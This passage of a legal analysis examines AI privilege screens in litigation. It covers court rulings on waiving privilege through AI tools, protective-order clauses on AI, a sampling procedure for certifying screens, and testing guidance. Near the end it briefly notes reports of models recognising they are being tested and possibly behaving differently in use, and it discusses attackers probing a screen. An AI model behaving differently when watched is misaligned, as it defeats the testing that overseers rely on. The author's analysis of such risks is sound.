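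Even a broad Rule 502(d) order may not prevent a waiver of privilege. In the passengers' sexual assault litigation against Uber, the company produced 1.7 million documents under such an order. The court then held that Uber had waived privilege over documents it released after a court-ordered second review. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *LCJ Amicus Brief on FRE 502(d) Waiver Orders* (2026), which supports Uber and gives only one side's account, objects that the judge ruled at a status conference without written argument. Uber has asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also supports Uber, lists the petition as pending on its case page, *In re Uber Technologies, Inc* (2026).

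Some parties cannot get a Rule 502(d) order. In April 2026, a federal court in Washington State refused Amazon one in *Medal v. Amazon* because the plaintiffs did not consent. The judge wrote that a litigant "cannot be forced into a Rule 502(d) order". Berman, in *Court Refuses to Enter Fed.R.Evid. 502(d) & "Clawback" Order Without Agreement*, disagrees and cites federal rulings from Ohio and Kansas that such orders need no agreement. He also points out that Rule 502(e) mentions agreements and Rule 502(d) does not. His reading of the rule is better. A judge may still decline to issue the order, but lack of consent should not be the reason.

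The Washington, D.C., judge who refused an order that July, in litigation over the administration of class-action settlements, gave another reason. According to Favro, the judge worried that parties would demand documents back long after their opponents had used them in a motion or deposition. The court proposed instead to apply Rule 502(b) generously, except where the recipient had already relied on the document or the disclosure was "careless or intentional". A party that had not tested its screen would therefore be in roughly the same position as Arena.

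### Giving the documents to the AI tool

A party can also disclose privileged material by entering it into an AI tool whose provider keeps it, even if no opponent receives it. In *United States v. Heppner*, the defendant's lawyers suggested that his exchanges with Anthropic's Claude contained information they had given him. Judge Jed Rakoff answered in a footnote that even if that information was privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by typing it in, just as he would have by telling any other outsider.

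Rakoff relied partly on the privacy policy that Claude's users accepted, which allowed Anthropic to train on what they typed and to disclose it to others, including government authorities. He also wrote that if counsel had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional working as the lawyer's agent, whose communications the privilege can cover.

Rakoff had announced his decision from the bench on February 10, 2026. The same day, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) in Michigan rejected a similar waiver argument in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* Sohyon Warner, who was suing her former employer without a lawyer, had used ChatGPT, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI. Patti found the request late and irrelevant. He added that the material was work product and that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, because generative AI programs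 "are tools, not persons".

The two rulings conflict only in part. Disclosure to almost any outsider can waive attorney–client privilege, but a party usually waives work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. Patti applied the work-product standard. Rakoff did not reach work-product waiver because he held that documents Heppner prepared on his own initiative were not work product. The judges disagree about whether a party can create work product without a lawyer and whether an AI provider counts as a third party.

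A privilege screen run on a hosted language model sends the provider every privileged document in the collection, so the point matters to producing parties. Their position looks much stronger than Heppner's if counsel directs the work and the contract forbids the provider to train on the documents or share them. Companies already give their files to e-discovery vendors, and the *McDermott* ruling mentions no argument that Arena waived anything by doing so. But *Heppner* leaves the question open, and a lawyer who pastes a client's emails into a consumer chatbot has no such contract.

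The recipient of a production can cause the same problem. If it has fed a document to a tool that trains on its inputs, it may be unable to return or destroy the document when the producing party asks for it back. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, residents near a chemical plant were suing its owners over emissions. The protective order already barred putting confidential documents into public AI tools. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell extended the ban to everything produced in discovery, partly because a party could not effectively claw back a privileged document it had produced by mistake once a public tool had absorbed it.

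The plaintiffs objected that the defendants had offered no cybersecurity expert, and that the plaintiffs could lawfully post the non-confidential documents on a website anyway. Mitchell found that the plaintiffs had never answered the point about clawback. She also thought parties would produce less or redact more without the ban. Her concern about clawback is sound for tools that train on what users enter, but whether a tool does so depends on its provider's terms, and the court had no expert evidence about any particular tool.

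Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, made the contract itself the test. Her clause, issued in Colorado five days after *Jeffries*, bars parties from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract:

- forbids it to store inputs or use them to train or improve its model
- forbids it to disclose them to others, except where the service depends on it and the recipient accepts equally strict duties
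- lets the user have the information deleted on request

The party must also keep written proof of these terms. The judge required Archie Morgan, who was suing a former employer without a lawyer, to name any tool he had already used on confidential files, but she agreed with Patti that work-product protection can cover a self-represented party's use of AI. She acknowledged that her clause would rule out most free and cheap tools and put people in Morgan's position at a disadvantage, so she warned both sides against marking too much as confidential.

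At least five federal district courts had issued or analysed protective order clauses on AI by early 2026, according to *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026). In May, however, a California magistrate judge refused to add AI terms to the court's model order in a case against the gaming company Roblox because his standing order already covered the subject, according to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026).

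Even a clear clause can be hard to satisfy, as Alan Tillman's trademark dispute with Airbnb shows. The Kansas court's optional form clause required parties to "ensure" that they could delete confidential information from an AI tool, that no unauthorised person could reach it and that the tool was secure. The version in Tillman's case required him to certify each point in writing first, but he had certified nothing before he gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access through a business-level ChatGPT account.

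Robinson reports that Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland, in her December 2 order, barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and made him pay Airbnb's costs for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had drafted with it. Tillman had told Airbnb that he could erase his own folder but "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Most users of a hosted model would have to say the same, unless the provider has promised deletion in a contract, as Dominguez Braswell's clause requires.

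## Certifying an AI screen for privileged or regulated material

A party that releases documents on the strength of an AI screen needs to show that few protected documents went out with them. No reported ruling appears to have ordered a full test of a privilege screen, but judges and researchers have worked out most of the parts separately. Grimm wanted random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged documents. The *Broiler Chicken* order mixed its samples so that the lawyer labelling them could not tell which group each document came from. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that the guarantees hold only if the screen stays fixed from before anyone opens the sample. Combined, these give a procedure:

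1. Define the collection, the legal test for what must stay back, and the number of escapes the party can accept.
2. Fix the model version, the prompt, the list of lawyers and outside parties, and the treatment of files the model cannot read.
3. Run the screen, make any planned human corrections, and freeze two piles, one to withhold and one to release.
4. Draw random samples from both piles, mix them, and give them to lawyers who did not set up the screen and cannot see its answers.
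5. Sample the riskiest groups more heavily, and weight the results to allow for it.
6. Calculate recall and the disclosure rate, each with a 95% limit.
7. Grade every miss by the harm it would do.
8. Repair the screen and test it again on documents that nobody has labelled.
9. Keep records that would let an outsider reconstruct the run.

### Settling the terms

Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to define what counts as complete before a review starts. For a privilege screen, that means writing down how many privileged documents it may release by mistake. A party with a Rule 502(d) order might accept 100 in a release of 96,000, while a hospital relying on HIPAA's safe harbor method cannot accept any remaining names. The party also has to decide what to count. If a screen withholds an email but releases the attached draft contract with the lawyer's comments, a count of emails would show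 no error.

The test should cover every document about to be released, however it was selected. Arena's list of privilege terms may have worked as intended and might have passed a test on its own, but a later instruction overrode it and let the emails through.

Files that the model fails to process should stay withheld until a person has read them. In Redgrave's study of a closed regulatory matter, 9 of the 16 files that aiR could not process were responsive.

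### Labels and risky groups

All the limits in step 6 assume that the lawyers recognise every privileged document they read. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend their limit on missed documents to imperfect labellers, but only if the party knows the minimum share of privileged documents that the labellers catch. The party can estimate this share by slipping known privileged documents into the batch. If the lawyers recognise all of 60 planted documents, the party can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of documents like those. The planted documents should be hard ones, such as a memo that passes on legal advice without naming a lawyer, because the easy ones rarely get past the screen.

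Sampling risky groups more heavily helps less than one might expect. Take the running example of a 96,000-document release that contains 100 privileged documents. Suppose 6,000 of the 96,000 mention a lawyer or scored just below the cut-off, and that 70 of the 100 escapes are among them. A typical result would look like this:

| Group | Documents to release | Sample | Privileged in sample | Estimated escapes |
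|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6,000 | 1,200 | 14 | 70 |
| All others | 90,000 | 2,400 | 1 | 38 |
| Total | 96,000 | 3,600 | 15 | 108 |

Each risky document in the sample represents 5 documents, and each ordinary one represents 37.5. Without those weights, 15 escapes in the sample of 3,600 would give a total of 400, about four times the weighted estimate.

A simple random sample of 3,600 would typically have found only four privileged documents. The weighted design gives the team 15 to learn from, and its estimate is typically off by about 37 documents instead of 51. But its guarantee is weaker. Setting an upper limit for each group and adding the two gives about 320 escapes at 95% confidence, against about 240 for the simple sample. Finding one privileged document in a sample of 2,400 ordinary ones is still consistent with about 200 in that group, and extra reading in the risky group can't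 change that. A party that needs a strong guarantee should therefore add the risky sample to a large ordinary one, rather than shrink the ordinary sample to make room for it.

### Why both figures are necessary

Recall depends mainly on the screen, while the disclosure rate also depends on how many privileged documents are screened. The table below assumes that the screen wrongly flags about 2% of non-privileged documents, as in the running example.

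| Privileged share of the collection | Disclosure rate at 80% recall | At 95% recall | At 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 2% | 0.42% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.56% | 0.11% |
| 24% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 0.32% |

The same screen, with 95% recall, lets through about one privileged document per thousand released when 2% of the collection is privileged and 16 per thousand when 24% is. The last row resembles Arena's files. The screen would have stopped most of the 5,400 privileged documents Arena sent to prosecutors, but about 270 would still have gone out. Those would have been more than 1% of the documents released, and Grossman thought a careful party should stay well below 1%. Reducing the share to 0.1% would have required recall of about 99.7%.

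A vendor could quote the 0.04% in the top row as proof of a good screen, although the screen misses one privileged document in five. If a customer then ran it on a legal department's files, the screen would release about six privileged documents in every hundred. A customer given only the recall figure would also need to sample its own collection to estimate richness before it could predict the disclosure rate.

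### Grading misses and repairing the screen

Neither figure reflects the difference between a routine email that schedules a call with counsel and a memo on how to settle the case. Courts have begun to consider such differences in importance for responsive documents. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen*, a 2023 Illinois case cited by Ahmadia and colleagues, the judge gave the parties a worksheet for estimating both the number and the materiality of the documents that a review found and missed. The worksheet could also help identify the source of a shortfall.

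A privilege screen could use a similar worksheet with harm in place of materiality. A rule written before the test could also fail the screen for a single grave miss, whatever the overall miss rate. Passing would still be weak evidence that there are no grave misses, because a random sample will probably contain none if they are few. Someone therefore has to directly search the documents to be released for known disputes, deals and lawyers.

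After repairing the screen, the party needs fresh labels. It can prepare for this by setting aside several random samples of the whole collection at the start and leaving them unlabelled. When the screen changes, the documents in a reserved sample that the new screen would release are a random sample of the new release pile. If the lawyers label only those documents, they do no unnecessary reading.

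### Records, and the Justice Department's memorandum

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, that AI systems typically give varying outputs for the same input. A record of the prompt therefore isn't enough to reconstruct a language model's run. The party also has to keep the model's answer for each document, the model version, the lists, the method of drawing each sample, every lawyer's labels, and any failed tests.

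Companies now have another reason to keep such records. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced a memorandum from Attorney General Todd Blanche that guides prosecutors in assessing compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Prosecutors consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the human instructions, decisions and warnings surrounding its AI, and of what the system did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memorandum's sample questions include whether independent staff could rebuild an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began.

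The memorandum imposes no new legal duties and requires no particular testing method or way of keeping records (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It supplements guidance on corporate compliance, which the department expanded in 2024 to cover AI risk. Prosecutors may credit a company whose programme matched its risks, even if the programme failed to prevent misconduct, and quick detection counts in the company's favour. Rule 502(b) takes a similar approach. Blanche also wrote that telling a system to "follow the law" does not by itself make a control effective. By the same reasoning, a prompt telling a model to withhold privileged documents is not evidence that the model withheld them.

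One of the memorandum's examples, zero data retention, creates a difficulty for privilege screens. Under this arrangement, an AI provider does not store prompts or outputs after processing them. Prosecutors are to consider whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. Lawyers have strong reasons to choose it, since *Heppner* depended partly on what the provider could do with the text, and Dominguez Braswell's clause forbids providers to store confidential inputs. A company can meet both demands by having the provider delete everything and keeping its own log. But a log with the model's reason for each decision will describe privileged advice, so the company has to protect the log as carefully as the documents.

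The memorandum applies only when prosecutors are investigating a company, and has no bearing on whether a civil litigant keeps its privilege. It covers records and controls but sets no error rate. Subramanian used Arena's emails to work out in some detail what had gone wrong, and those emails were a large part of the evidence against Arena.

### From a fixed collection to a stream

Every review that the courts have examined covered one collection of documents that already existed when the test began. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give one version of their guarantees for a fixed collection and another for future documents, a difference that matters outside litigation. For a fixed collection, the guarantee holds whatever the documents are like, because only the choice of sample is random. For future documents, the party has to assume that they will come from the same distribution as the ones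 it sampled.

The contents of a hospital's letters or a company's email soon change. Suppose a screen catches 95% of privileged messages, and the company then moves a tenth of its legal discussions to a chat system where the screen catches only 40%. Recall drops to about 90% and the number of missed messages doubles, even though the screen itself has not changed. Baron, Sayed and Oard saw this kind of decline when they trained classifiers for deliberative documents on one official's files and tested them on another's.

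The provider of a hosted model may also replace it. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, and listed drift, a gradual change in a system's behaviour or inputs, among the things organisations find hard to detect. They left open how often to check for it. They also cited cases in which models recognised that they were being tested, so a model might behave differently in use. This seems a minor worry for a screen that reads ordinary files, provided the test files look like the real ones.

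Continuously checking a sample helps, but some protected documents will still get out before lawyers are likely to find one, and the number doesn't depend on how severe the failure is. If lawyers read a random 1% of what the screen releases, about 300 protected documents will have gone out before they have a 95% chance of having seen one. That takes a day or two in a severe failure and months in a mild one. Reading 2% halves the number of documents released.

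An organisation can avoid this by holding documents back and testing each day's batch as if it were a separate production. But small batches are expensive to test because lawyers must review a large share of each one. To rule out ten or more escapes in a batch of 10,000, they would have to review a sample of about 2,600 documents and find none. Holding documents back also delays their release, so the method doesn't work for an assistant that answers questions as users ask them.

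The unit of sampling changes for an assistant that searches a set of files and passes the relevant passages to a language model. For such systems, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat each combination of a question and a passage as one item. A screen that decides which passages a user may see would need a similar approach, because a passage may be safe to show one user and not another. But questions that users have not yet asked can't be sampled.

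Some of those questions will come from people trying to get past the screen. Average performance on ordinary documents is a fair measure in discovery, because employees usually wrote their emails with no thought of a privilege screen. It is misleading when an attacker can keep trying. A screen that stops 99% of attempts has about a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose a stress test in which the auditor makes altered versions of protected items and measures how many get past the screen. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of alteration the auditor declared beforehand.

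### What a lawsuit provides

The *Broiler Chicken* order treated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate search for responsive documents. In the running example, a privilege screen with 80% recall would release 400 privileged documents.

Duplicates make the comparison worse. A search that misses nine copies of a responsive email but finds the tenth loses nothing, because the opponent can read the tenth, whereas missing a single copy of a secret is enough to disclose it. If a piece of legal advice appears in ten differently worded emails and a screen catches each with 95% probability, the chance of catching all ten is about 60%. At 80% recall, it is about 11%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a screen that catches one version will often catch the others. A certificate should still count distinct secrets as well as documents, particularly for patients who appear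 in many records.

Litigants can also tolerate some escapes because a clawback under Rule 502 recovers part of what they lose. A clawback can't undo the harm of disclosing a diagnosis or a classified location, because that harm comes from other people knowing it. Grossman's standard came from a setting where parties can demand documents back, so it would be too lenient for a hospital or an intelligence agency.

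In court, moreover, opponents look for errors. They spotted the privileged documents in *Victor Stanley* and *Wilson*, and a judge then ruled on the consequences. Outside court, a patient whose name remains in a published data set may never find out, and neither may a researcher who received incomplete records because a screen flagged too much. An agency or hospital that certifies its own screen therefore needs to pay an outside auditor to draw the samples and publish the counts. Self-certification can fail badly even in litigation, as the managed review in the Redgrave study showed.

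### Current guidance on testing AI

General standards for testing AI are appearing, but they leave the hard decisions to the user. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (ISO, 2025) applies ISO's existing software-testing standards to AI. Organisations identify a system's risks and choose tests to match. SGS, a company that sells testing, says in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) that the series covers test documentation, data quality and model testing. A further part on verification and validation, which ISO (2026) lists as a draft, extends to simulation and formal mathematical methods.

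NIST takes a similar position. In August 2026 it published for comment a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments, described in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Marks (2026), a compliance consultant, observes that the draft contains no standard list of tests for every system to pass, and warns companies against turning it into a checklist. NIST's January draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

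A company could follow all of this guidance and still release documents through a screen with 80% recall, as long as it wrote down why that was acceptable. This flexibility makes sense for guidance that covers everything from chatbots to medical imaging. But for document screens, someone still has to set the acceptable error rate, choose the sample and decide who labels it, and the e-discovery protocols are the most detailed models to follow.

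### Certifying the product or the use

Grossman and Cormack wanted an independent body to certify review tools. A law firm, a clinic and a town council could then all rely on one expensive test instead of each paying for its own. A central tester can keep its data secret, so vendors can't tune their products to it, and can afford specialists to attack the screen. It can also compare products on the same files and find faults that affect every use, such as aiR's lack of access to the dates stored with documents.

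NIST began a similar program in July 2026. It grades models on data that NIST supplies only for this purpose, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. Document screening is not among them.

The case for certifying each use is that the known failures came from how the tools were used. Even the best product on the market would have released Arena's emails if it had followed the same instruction. A certificate issued to Relativity couldn't cover the choices each customer's lawyer makes when setting up Relativity's privilege tool. Results also depend on the files. The same screen's disclosure rate can vary more than a hundredfold with richness alone, as the table above shows.

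Central product tests should be used to choose which AI screens to try, and a separate test of each use should determine whether documents may be released. A product test can rule a tool out, since a screen that misses a third of the privileged documents in a fair test is unlikely to be safe elsewhere. It can't establish that a particular release contains fewer than some number of privileged documents, because that number depends on documents the tester never saw. A fair product test for privilege would also need a better labelled collection than the Enron emails.

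Testing every use would burden small organisations most, because the sample needed to show that a disclosure rate is below 1% hardly depends on the size of the release. If no protected documents turn up, a company releasing 100,000 documents has to read about 300 of them, or 0.3%, while a clinic releasing 1,000 letters has to read about 260, or roughly a quarter. Even if it passes, the clinic could still release as many as nine letters that identify a patient, so it would do better to have someone read all 1,000.
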